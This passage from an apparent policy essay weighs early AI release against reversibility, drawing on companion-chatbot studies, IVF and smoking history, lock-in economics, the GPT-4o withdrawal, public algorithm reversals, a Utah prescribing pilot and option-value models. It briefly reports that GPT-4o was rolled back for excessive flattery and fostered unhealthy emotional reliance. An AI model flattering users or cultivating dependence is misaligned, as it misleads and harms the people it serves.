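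The same trial shows that repeated use does not always make people like a product more. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Those with warm versions still ended the month keener to seek AI companionship in future, though it had not detectably improved their mental health or social lives. About 23% of all participants came to like their chatbot less but became sadder when conversations ended. A company would be wrong to treat their continued use as approval.

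Some changes of mind about AI companionship do look like learning, because people are correcting an earlier underestimate. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants spent five minutes with an AI and then rated its emotional support higher than they had expected, including those who had wanted a human partner.

People who talked to a human stranger also corrected a mistaken expectation, as they found the stranger less judgmental than they had feared. When asked whom they would choose next time, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI picked an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Each group learned about the kind of partner it was given, but outside an experiment people will mostly learn about AI, because companion chatbots are cheap and always available, while willing strangers are not. In the month-long study with OpenAI, the share who would discuss personal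 matters with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People whose ChatGPT validated their feelings more often were more likely to end up choosing AI, perhaps because they found it supportive or because its flattery won them over.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came close to testing what people do when the technology is absent. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either a day or two weeks, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Those who stopped for two weeks saw more people in person and became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap was 0.16. Some of them said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally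 have asked an AI.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and probably few had connected it with feeling lonely. They could hardly have noticed the connection through daily use, because they had nothing to compare it with until the researchers took ChatGPT away. Afterwards they said they were using AI less than the other group, but ChatGPT's own records, which about half of the participants shared, showed no significant difference. They seem to have gone back to it, perhaps because they thought it was worth the loneliness, or perhaps out of habit. The experiment also left out anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may be the most attached to it.

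Over longer periods the evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start were using chatbots more for companionship by the end. People who kept up heavy use spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. Loneliness could have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it, and the 63% who did not answer again may have differed from those who did.

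Nobody seems to have tested whether users of companion chatbots still respond to evidence of harm. The best evidence on whether informed non-users agree with users comes from Meta's 2023 forum, after which American users and non-users still differed over romantic chatbots, though age may explain much of that gap. On present evidence, Premise 4 is partly true of companion chatbots. People who use them learn that the chatbots are more supportive than expected, but use also changes some beliefs for no good reason and does little to reveal what people are missing.

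### In vitro fertilization and cigarettes

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, is a common example of a technology that people feared and then accepted. The first "test-tube baby", Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, politicians and the public had viewed the research with horror, but "revulsion swiftly gave way to approval" once the baby was born healthy.

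The timing suggests that people were learning about IVF rather than getting used to it. Kiefer's *Gallup Brain* describes a Gallup poll from 4 to 7 August in which 60% of Americans favoured IVF and 28% opposed it, while 53% said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. Less than two weeks had passed since the birth, which was too soon for people to have got used to IVF, but the birth had given them new evidence that the procedure could produce a normal baby, which doctors had debated. The public was also well informed, since 93% had heard of the birth and most could describe the procedure fairly accurately.

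The Center for Genetics and Society, which is critical of human genetic engineering, disputes the claim that people were horrified by IVF at first and later came to accept it. It says the first IVF birth inspired wonder and hope from the start, and accuses people of rewriting this history to answer objections to cloning and "designer babies". If the Center is right, IVF is a poor example of a panic that faded, and it still doesn't show that people accepted a technology because they got used to it.

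Opinion in Australia changed more slowly. Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003), in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, report that approval of IVF for infertile married couples was 77% in 1981, fell by about 8 points the next year, perhaps because of bad publicity about discarded embryos, and reached 86% in 2001. People did not come to accept every related practice. In 1982, 32% approved of a surrogate carrying another couple's embryo. In 1993, 53% approved if she was unpaid but only 30% if she was paid, a distinction that habit alone would not obviously lead people to draw.

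Some acceptance of IVF may still depend on people not thinking about it. According to The Conversation, the public response to reproductive technology became more subdued as the techniques grew more powerful. In Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable in May 2024, but 43% thought it wrong to destroy frozen embryos created through IVF, so at least a quarter held both views. The anti-abortion group SPUC, in *IVF acceptable only because public isn’t aware of human price tag*, attributes this to ignorance. Some people may not know that clinics destroy embryos, while others may approve of IVF only when no embryos are destroyed. A pollster could test SPUC's explanation by telling half the sample what happens to unused embryos before asking about IVF.

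Cigarettes have the opposite history. By the middle of the twentieth century more than two in five American adults smoked, and smoking was normal in offices, aeroplanes and hospitals. Yet in 1958 only 44% of Americans believed that it caused cancer. Smokers had learned from decades of use that cigarettes were pleasant and calming, but they could not learn about the cancer risk this way, because the disease takes many years to develop and most smokers never get it.

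The evidence that smoking causes cancer came from researchers rather than from smokers' own experience. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other patients, and American researchers did similar work. The US Surgeon General endorsed the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer in 1964, while tobacco companies were still disputing it. By 1968, 78% of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer. People who had grown used to cigarettes could still learn from evidence, but it reached them late.

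In 2004 the psychologist Geoffrey Fong and colleagues reported on a survey of more than 8,000 smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. About nine in ten said they would not have started smoking if they could live their lives over again. They still smoked, because dependence can last regardless of what people think of the product.

Doll and Hill could find the link between smoking and lung cancer because some people smoked much less than others, or not at all. Researchers studying how chatbots affect users need a similar comparison, which gets harder to make as more people use chatbots. Zhao and colleagues had to create one by paying people to stop using them.

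## Lock-in and the chance to reverse a release

Premise 5 is that society can still restrict or withdraw AI after learning from its use. This fails if lock-in comes first, making AI too hard to leave even when people know of something better. Lock-in, which can happen in several ways, is how control becomes "costly and slow" in the Collingridge dilemma. If a government decided to restrict AI, its restrictions would also have to cover people who refuse to give it up, whom Zhao and colleagues could leave out of their experiment.

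### Increasing returns to adoption

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that a market for such technologies can settle on one that is not the best, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

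Suppose two AI assistants, A and B, compete for equal numbers of writers and programmers. Writers value A at 10 and B at 8, and programmers value A at 8 and B at 10. Each assistant also gains 1 in value for each user it already has, perhaps because its maker learns from them. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever assistant is worth more to them, and keep it.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
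|---|---|---|
| To a writer | 10 + users of A | 8 + users of B |
| To a programmer | 8 + users of A | 10 + users of B |

At first writers choose A and programmers choose B. But a programmer will prefer A if

8 + users of A > 10 + users of B

which happens once A leads by more than 2 users. After that everyone picks A, and its lead grows with each new user. B would win in the same way if it got ahead. The outcome depends on who happens to arrive early, and in this example one assistant gets far enough ahead after nine users on average.

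If the government would rather people used B, the subsidy it needs depends on when it acts. A subsidy of slightly more than 3 will make the next programmer choose B when A leads by 5 users, but it has to be more than 98 when A leads by 100.

The winning product can also be much worse than the loser. Suppose each user adds 3 to B's value and still adds 1 to A's. If the first three people are writers, A is then worth 11 to a programmer and B is worth 10, so the programmer chooses A, as does everyone afterwards. After 100 users, A is worth 108 to a programmer. If those 100 people had chosen B, B would be worth 310. This happens even though each person chose the better assistant available at the time.

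*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of the theory, uses the QWERTY keyboard as a real example. The layout kept the keys of early typewriters from jamming, and it survived because typists had learned it and employers had bought typewriters that used it. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this example, arguing that there was little good evidence that rival layouts were faster.

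Arthur also imagines an island where drivers may choose either side of the road. Once most drivers keep to one side, paying individuals to switch would be useless. But a government can move everyone at once, as Sweden did when it switched traffic from the left to the right overnight in September 1967. Swedish voters had rejected the change by a large majority twelve years earlier. Governments can therefore undo lock-in, though this takes a larger and better organised effort than acting at the start would have.

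The model fits AI only partly. People can use two assistants or switch between them, and Arthur notes that products can share a market if the gains from adoption level off. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, so the market has not yet settled on one company. But Premise 5 is about whether society can restrict AI, and competition among suppliers doesn't make that easier. Whichever company people choose, their employers and schools start to assume that everyone has an assistant. The alternative to AI is often a person doing the work, and fewer people will be able to do that work if nobody pays them to learn it.

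### Investment and jobs

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that it had about $895 billion in spending commitments. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

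Money a company has already spent is no reason to keep a harmful product, because the money is gone whether or not the company withdraws it. But a company that owes twenty years' rent on a data centre needs customers for twenty years, so the company, its lenders and its landlords all have reason to oppose rules that would reduce its sales. Such commitments are a stronger obstacle to restricting AI in general than to banning a particular use, because a data centre can run a medical model as easily as a companion chatbot.

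Most workers don't yet depend heavily on AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Most employees could probably still do their jobs if they lost access to it immediately.

These figures don't show how many employers could still go back to working without AI. An insurer that uses AI to draft customer letters can go back within a week if the clerks who used to write them still work there. If it dismissed the clerks two years ago, it will have to recruit and train new ones first. To judge Premise 5, a government would need to know how many organisations have kept the people and skills to manage without AI, which surveys of use do not measure.

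Companies that build software on a model also need time to replace it, even when the developer recommends a newer one. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its public list of models it is retiring, promises them at least six months' notice for most models, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster. OpenAI usually recommends a replacement, but it named none when it told developers in March 2026 that it would remove the video generator Sora 2 from its programming interface in September.

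### Companies that grow too big to ban

Some companies plan to become hard to restrict. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes businesses whose plans depend heavily on getting the law changed. These companies often start in a legal grey area, grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and call on their users for political support.

Uber is their best-known example. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit Uber's growth. Barry and Pollman's 2016 draft of the article describes how the company offered free rides to people willing to protest at City Hall and added a "de Blasio" button to its app. Anyone who pressed it saw a predicted wait of 25 minutes and a link to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

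Uber's victory lasted until 2018, when New York stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars after several more years of heavy traffic and falling incomes for drivers. Supporters of Premise 5 can fairly say that the city learned from experience and then acted. But the service had grown enormously by then, and the city capped it without trying to remove it.

*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that such companies can create "opportunities for democratic feedback". This is close to Premise 2, since New Yorkers who had used Uber knew what they stood to lose. But the people who emailed City Hall were mostly those Uber could reach through its app. Taxi drivers whose licences were losing value and bus passengers stuck in the extra traffic had no similar button for sending their objections.

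AI companies have a similar advantage. Hundreds of millions of people open their products every week, and a company could show them all a political message. Some in the industry already spend heavily on ordinary politics. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. However, the industry does not always resist new rules. OpenAI, for example, now backs some California bills.

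### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Unlike Uber's users, whom the company had to organise, users of GPT-4o organised themselves against its maker, OpenAI. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024, and it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint he saw on a ChatGPT forum.

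OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying customers. Altman called the sudden removal "a mistake", as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported, and promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired the model again.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it as a "partner" in a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. Many also objected to having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai concludes that taking away people's choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights, although posts alone cannot prove this. The posts help explain why some people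 protested, but they came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such feelings were.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models now had more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates the dependence, because only paying customers could choose the model by then, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is still hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again. Fortune (2026) reported that when Altman appeared on a live podcast, one of the hosts told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving. This time OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

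Organisations got longer to adapt than individuals did. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could keep building on some versions for much longer. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from its programming interface on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). That is more than seventeen months after OpenAI first tried to withdraw the model in a day.

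So a company can withdraw a model that people depend on, but it may have to give them time and a substitute. But GPT-4o was an easy test for Premise 5, because people who lost it could continue in the same app with a newer and generally more capable model. If a government withdrew a capability because it was dangerous, it could offer people only something less capable, or nothing.

The people most attached to a product may also be those it harms most. In April 2025 OpenAI had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Wu notes that in a later discussion of ChatGPT's safety, OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The users who protested may have understood their own needs better than OpenAI did, but OpenAI could not tell from the strength of their protest whether the model was good for them. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers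 why companies may keep such models in service longer than is technically justified.

Some campaigners now want to make withdrawal impossible. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 量子位, describes a 7 October proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights so that people could run the model without the company. This is a reasonable request for users who have lost a companion, but once people had downloaded the weights, neither OpenAI nor a government could recall them.

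Character.AI made a more drastic change in November 2025, after lawsuits over harm to children. It limited under-18s to two hours a day of open-ended conversation with its characters, then reduced the limit, and finally ended these conversations for them. It offered them other features, but not an equivalent chatbot. Companies can evidently withdraw a popular service from a group of users without offering a close substitute, at least when the group is young and the harm has been in the news.

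### Public systems that governments gave up

Public opposition has ended several uses of algorithms by governments, and these cases are the best evidence for Premise 5.

| System | Who could stop it | Who objected or suffered harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smart city" district in Toronto, proposed in 2017 | A public agency and one company | Residents and privacy campaigners | The company withdrew in 2020, before building it |
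| Exam-grading algorithm in England, 2020 | The government and its exam regulator | Students who got lower grades than their teachers had predicted | The government dropped the algorithm's grades four days after publishing them |
| Predictive policing in New Orleans | The city | Residents and civil liberties groups | The city gave it up in 2018 |
| Fraud detection for Dutch childcare benefits | The tax authority | Thousands of families it wrongly accused | The authority stopped using the algorithm, and the government resigned in 2021 |

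Toronto differs because nobody had lived in the district. A company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, wanted to fill it with sensors and use the data to manage traffic, energy and waste. Residents objected to the surveillance without needing to experience it first. It is unclear how much their objections helped stop the project, because the company blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

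After the pandemic forced England to cancel school exams, a grading algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Each student could compare the two grades and see whether the algorithm had lowered theirs. The government was able to switch to the teachers' grades within days because it still had them. This made the results more generous than in earlier years, but it required no new staff or equipment.

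New Orleans is evidence that long use does not always produce lock-in. The police had worked with the data company Palantir for about six years, but the city ended the arrangement within weeks of a press report in February 2018. Most residents had not known about the system until the reporting, so they had neither come to depend on it nor learned from its use.

The Dutch government could stop using its algorithm but could not undo the damage. Officials had ordered families to repay large sums, often because of minor errors or false suspicions of fraud. Some families lost their homes, and the state later offered each of them at least €30,000. Withdrawing a system only prevents further harm, so even if Premise 5 is true, the harm done before withdrawal counts against release.

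In England, New Orleans and the Netherlands, a single public body controlled each system and could be held responsible for it. The direct users were officials, so few members of the public would miss it. Journalists could find specific people it had harmed or might harm. These features made reversal easier. But these cases can't be used to estimate how often governments reverse course, because systems that stay in use without a scandal get much less attention than those that cause one.

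General-purpose AI mostly lacks these features. Companies in several countries offer it, and some publish their models' weights. About half of American adults have used chatbots, and many would miss them. If one supplier withdraws, customers can often go to another. In 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to American police after public protests, but police could still buy it from smaller companies such as Clearview AI.

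Particular uses of AI can still have identifiable victims and few defenders, and governments have restricted some of them. The EU banned nudification tools, and California made rules for companion chatbots after a mother described her son's death. In August 2026 Florida's attorney general tried to go further by asking a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety approval (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*, 2026). He also asked for limits on ChatGPT's conversations with minors. Neither request would take away a product that adults already use. Premise 5 is fairly plausible for narrow uses and unreleased models, and much less plausible for the assistants that millions of people rely on.

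### Trials that can still be stopped

A trial can be designed from the start to prevent lock-in. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats introducing any new technology as an experiment on society, because nobody can foresee all its effects. He proposes sixteen conditions for such experiments, based on the principles that govern medical research.

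Several of the conditions are about keeping the experiment reversible. The people in charge must be able and willing to change or stop it. They should expand it deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more, and keep its design flexible so that society does not become locked in. Harm should be reversible, or those who suffer it should receive compensation. It must also be clear who is responsible for monitoring and stopping the experiment.

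In medical research, each volunteer must consent. Van de Poel thinks this rule cannot apply to a technology that affects everybody, because one person could then veto it however much it would benefit the rest. He asks instead that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that the people affected be able to influence it and withdraw from it. Early chatbot releases did badly by these standards. No such body approved ChatGPT, which spread to many millions of people within weeks. Users could stop using it, but teachers could not escape its effects while their students had it.

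Van de Poel also requires experimenters to use other reasonable means of learning about risks and benefits before they try a technology on society. This favours laboratory tests and small trials over early public release, but not waiting indefinitely, because some effects appear only in real use. He does not intend his conditions as a checklist, and accepts that stronger moral reasons can sometimes override them.

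A pilot in Utah comes closer to meeting them. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using an AI system, with the state's approval, to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review (2026), explains that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the system's decisions after it makes them for the next 400 patients, then check a weekly sample.

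The pilot's design limits the harm. Acne is rarely dangerous, and a patient can usually stop using a cream. Utah's doctors can still prescribe one, so the state could end the pilot without leaving many people untreated. Because physicians check every decision at first, they have a good chance of noticing mistakes before patients do.

The weakness of the design is that the stages depend on the number of patients, which does not show how well the system has done. Suppose the first 100 patients include no case of serious harm. Even if the true rate of such harm were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none:

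0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So a perfect record at that point could not confidently rule out a rate just below 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, the equivalent limit is about 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, but not for drugs that can kill. A safer rule would set an acceptable error rate in advance and require the company to return to full review if the system exceeded it.

Looser review also makes the experiment less informative. With a weekly sample, physicians will take longer to notice a rare mistake, or a gradual decline after the company updates its software. They will also have less practice making these decisions themselves. The state could reduce both problems by having physicians assess some randomly chosen patients without seeing the system's recommendations. This would cost more, but it would keep physicians able to take over from the system and show whether the system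 still performed as well as they did.

The features that keep the pilot reversible also limit what Utah can learn from it. With a few hundred patients, Utah can learn whether the system chooses suitable creams, but not whether dermatologists will close their practices once most people get prescriptions from AI, or whether young doctors will still learn to recognise the rare rash that looks like acne. To find out, Utah would have to expand the system until doctors had begun to change their careers because of it, and by then it would be harder to stop.

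## Weighing what is learned against what cannot be undone

Anyone deciding whether to release AI early must choose, as Utah must with its acne pilot, between learning more and keeping the harm reversible. Nobody knows the real odds, but a simple calculation can show how good the chances of learning from an early release, and of being able to withdraw it, would have to be to justify it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

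Economists first studied this problem in decisions about nature. Suppose a government can keep a forest or clear it for farming. It knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not whether the forest's plants contain a valuable medicine. If it clears the forest now, it cannot get the plants back. If it waits, it loses a few harvests but can still choose either course once it knows more.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs is often a reason to restrict an activity. They called the benefit of being able to act on later knowledge "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for it: the outcome must be uncertain, the choice must be hard to reverse, and waiting must bring new information. But waiting can also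 do permanent damage, as when governments put off action on climate change and the planet warms in the meantime.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stressed that option value is one consideration to weigh, and that immediate development can still be best even when it is irreversible. They also separated two ways of learning. An oil company has to start developing a site, by drilling, to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that if people can learn only by developing, the case for some development gets stronger. They thought environmental decisions were more often like the forest, while supporters of early release think AI is more like the oil field.

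### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company has a new AI product that will last two years. There is a 30% chance (p) that it is harmful, in which case it does society 30 units of harm (L) in each year of use. Otherwise it brings society 10 units of benefit (B) a year. Nobody knows at the start whether it is harmful.

If the company releases the product at once, everyone knows the truth by the end of the first year. A good product stays on sale. If the product is harmful, the government tries to withdraw it and succeeds with probability r. The expected value of early release is

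2B(1 − p) − pL(2 − r) = 14 − 9(2 − r) = 9r − 4

The 14 is two years of benefits multiplied by the 70% chance that the product is good. The rest is the expected harm, which lasts one year if withdrawal works and two if it fails.

If the company waits a year instead, tests and research reveal the truth with probability q, which is 0.5 here. The company then releases the product for the second year if it is good. If the research settles nothing, release would bring an expected benefit of 7 and an expected loss of 9, so the company should keep the product back. Waiting is therefore worth

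q(1 − p)B = 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 3.5

A government that had to make a permanent decision now would reject the product and get 0, so the 3.5 is the option value of waiting.

Under these assumptions, early release beats waiting only if 9r − 4 is more than 3.5, so withdrawal would have to work more than five times in six (r above about 0.83). Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption changed | Value of early release | Value of waiting | Early release is better if |
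|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9r − 4 | 3.5 | r is above 0.83 |
| Waiting teaches nothing (q = 0) | 9r − 4 | 0 | r is above 0.44 |
| Waiting usually reveals the truth (q = 0.8) | 9r − 4 | 5.6 | Never |
| Harm is ten times as large (L = 300) | 90r − 166 | 3.5 | Never |
| Harm is less likely (p = 0.2) | 6r + 4 | 5 | r is above 0.17 |

The second row is the strong form of Premise 2, that people cannot judge AI without using it. This premise greatly strengthens the case for early release, but withdrawal still has to work nearly half the time. Evidence that people can learn a good deal from briefings and research suggests that q is well above 0 for many questions.

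Premises 4 and 5 interact. If withdrawal works 90% of the time, early release is worth 4.1, which is more than waiting. But suppose that in a fifth of the harmful cases, people have grown so used to the product that the government never tries to withdraw it. The effective chance of withdrawal falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and early release is worth about 2.5, which is less than waiting. Even if this happened in only one harmful case in ten, the effective chance would be 0.81, still slightly too low for early release to be the better choice.

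The example makes a generous assumption about Premise 3, that a year of use always reveals what people need to know. If use sometimes fails to reveal it, early release must succeed in doing so in about four cases out of five to be better than waiting, even if withdrawal never fails.

Premise 6 sets a limit that no other factor can offset. When L is 300, early release loses at least 76 on average, because the first year's harm happens before anyone can withdraw the product. Even raising L from 30 to 35 is enough to make waiting at least as good as early release, whatever the value of r.

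Two years is a short life for a technology. If the product lasted ten years and the company could test it again each year, r would have to exceed about 0.94 instead of 0.83, because a year's delay would lose a smaller share of the benefits and a failed withdrawal would do harm for much longer.

### A model in which slow adoption is best

Economists have built fuller versions of this calculation. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have a disastrous use, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some of them cannot switch back. The paper's example is a school system that cannot remove language models even after learning that they harm students.

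The model's most important assumption is that society learns as time passes, at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will come. In the numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By the model's formula, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 8%.

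A sector should adopt the technology only when

gain from using it this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from the disaster

The gain from adopting the technology grows as it improves, and the chance of disaster falls as years pass without one. The best course is therefore to adopt slowly at first, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up later. In one example, where the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

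If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly, because its greater capabilities would also make a disaster worse and because a short delay gives up little compared with the large benefits still to come. This holds only where the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces in that sector. Where the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

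In this model, companies left to themselves adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In the worked example, too, a company that received the whole benefit but bore only a third of the loss would value early release at 8 + 3r and waiting at 5.5. It would release at once, even if withdrawal were impossible.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on use, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Releasing a general-purpose model to the public makes such a rule hard to apply, because a bank, a school and a hospital can all start using the model on the same day.

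### A model in which use is the way to learn

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes the assumption about learning. Its model also has two periods, and a single planner chooses how widely people adopt AI in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

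If the planner can reverse adoption, it should go ahead quickly, even if it expects AI to do slightly more harm than good in the first period, because the small expected loss lets it find out whether a larger gain is available. In the worked example with perfect withdrawal, the planner should choose full release whenever the chance of harm is below 40%. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, says the precautionary argument is then "turned on its head".

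The case for speed is weaker if adoption is irreversible. Gans compares a planner's best choice when it can learn with its best choice when it cannot. On present evidence, an "optimistic" planner expects AI to do more good than harm, and a "pessimistic" one expects the opposite.

| How the planner learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Optimist: adopt more slowly. Pessimist: adopt faster if the risk is not too high |
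| From laboratory work | No change | Optimist: adopt more slowly. Pessimist: no change |

An optimist who would otherwise release AI to everyone should hold back a little, in case it turns out to be harmful. A mild pessimist may do better to let some people use it and find out whether it is harmful than to withhold it entirely.

The two papers disagree mainly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can learn about harm without using AI, and Gans assumes they cannot. The first assumption fits hacking fairly well, since Anthropic discovered what Mythos Preview could do before the public had it. Gans's assumption is better for effects that depend on how people respond. A laboratory can measure whether a chatbot writes a good essay, but not whether a generation of students will lose interest in writing their own, or learn more because each has a tutor.

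Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, and that a few sectors could experiment. Both papers use schools as an example, one because AI may be hard to remove from them and the other because its effects there are hard to predict. Both points are probably right, so schools face both parts of the Collingridge dilemma.

Gans's assumption that more use always means more learning is doubtful, because researchers need non-users for comparison. Beyond some point, people may learn less from wider adoption.

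### Learning from a small release

Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that even when people can learn only by developing something, they may not need to develop much of it. An oil company can drill one exploratory well. In the worked example, suppose the company releases the product to a tenth of its possible users and their experience reveals the whole truth. The first year then costs 0.2 on average instead of 2, and a failed withdrawal does a tenth of the harm. This small release is worth

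5.9 + 0.9r

A trial of this size is worth more than waiting, and more than a full release could be worth even if it could be completely withdrawn. If people could learn everything they need to from such a trial, neither general release nor waiting would be the best policy.

The result depends on how quickly knowledge grows with use. If a release to a tenth of users has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the truth, it is worth at most 0.5, and waiting is far better. A small trial is therefore more useful for learning how individuals use AI agents than for learning how agents affect wages.

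Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy of this sort. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must test it in a restricted setting. If testing is required, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve public release or withdraw the system. They find that taxes alone work less well, partly because regulators cannot observe how risky developers think their systems are.

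In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how fast a company may expand a technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company may know more than the regulator and may also care less about harm to others. The cap stops it from going too fast but lets it go more slowly. If it does go more slowly, it has probably learned something worrying, and society gains from its caution. They prove that such a cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows.

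That is more careful than the iterative deployment that companies practise, because someone other than the company sets the pace. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not oppose AI development. They think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks.

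### What the calculations leave out

Each of these models adds up gains and losses as if one person received them all. A product that makes life slightly easier for millions of people and ruins the lives of a few thousand may count as a net gain. The women and girls in Grok's fake nudes got none of the benefit that others got from using it. Deciding whether such a trade is fair requires a principle about who may impose risks on whom, which the values of r and q cannot provide.

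A net benefit does not amount to consent either. A planner in an economic model can release a product because the experiment is informative, even if the people it affects have refused to take part. The models also don't account for changes in people's values, which may lead people to stop counting some of a product's effects as losses.

The result also depends heavily on who chooses the numbers. If the chance of harm is 30%, early release needs withdrawal to work 83% of the time, but if the chance is 20%, withdrawal needs to work only 17% of the time. A company and its critics could agree on everything else and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the chance of harm is 20% and the other 30%. No available evidence about AI is precise enough to settle a disagreement that small. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic deliberation to decide where the limits should be and who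 should set them, so even a formal theory of the best policy needs something like Premise 1.

Waiting may be worth more than these models imply, because developers can use the time to make a product safer as well as to study it. Suppose that, in the worked example, a year of safety work cuts the chance of harm from 30% to 20%. Waiting is then worth 5, which immediate release can equal only if withdrawal never fails. But Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so the extra time may achieve little.

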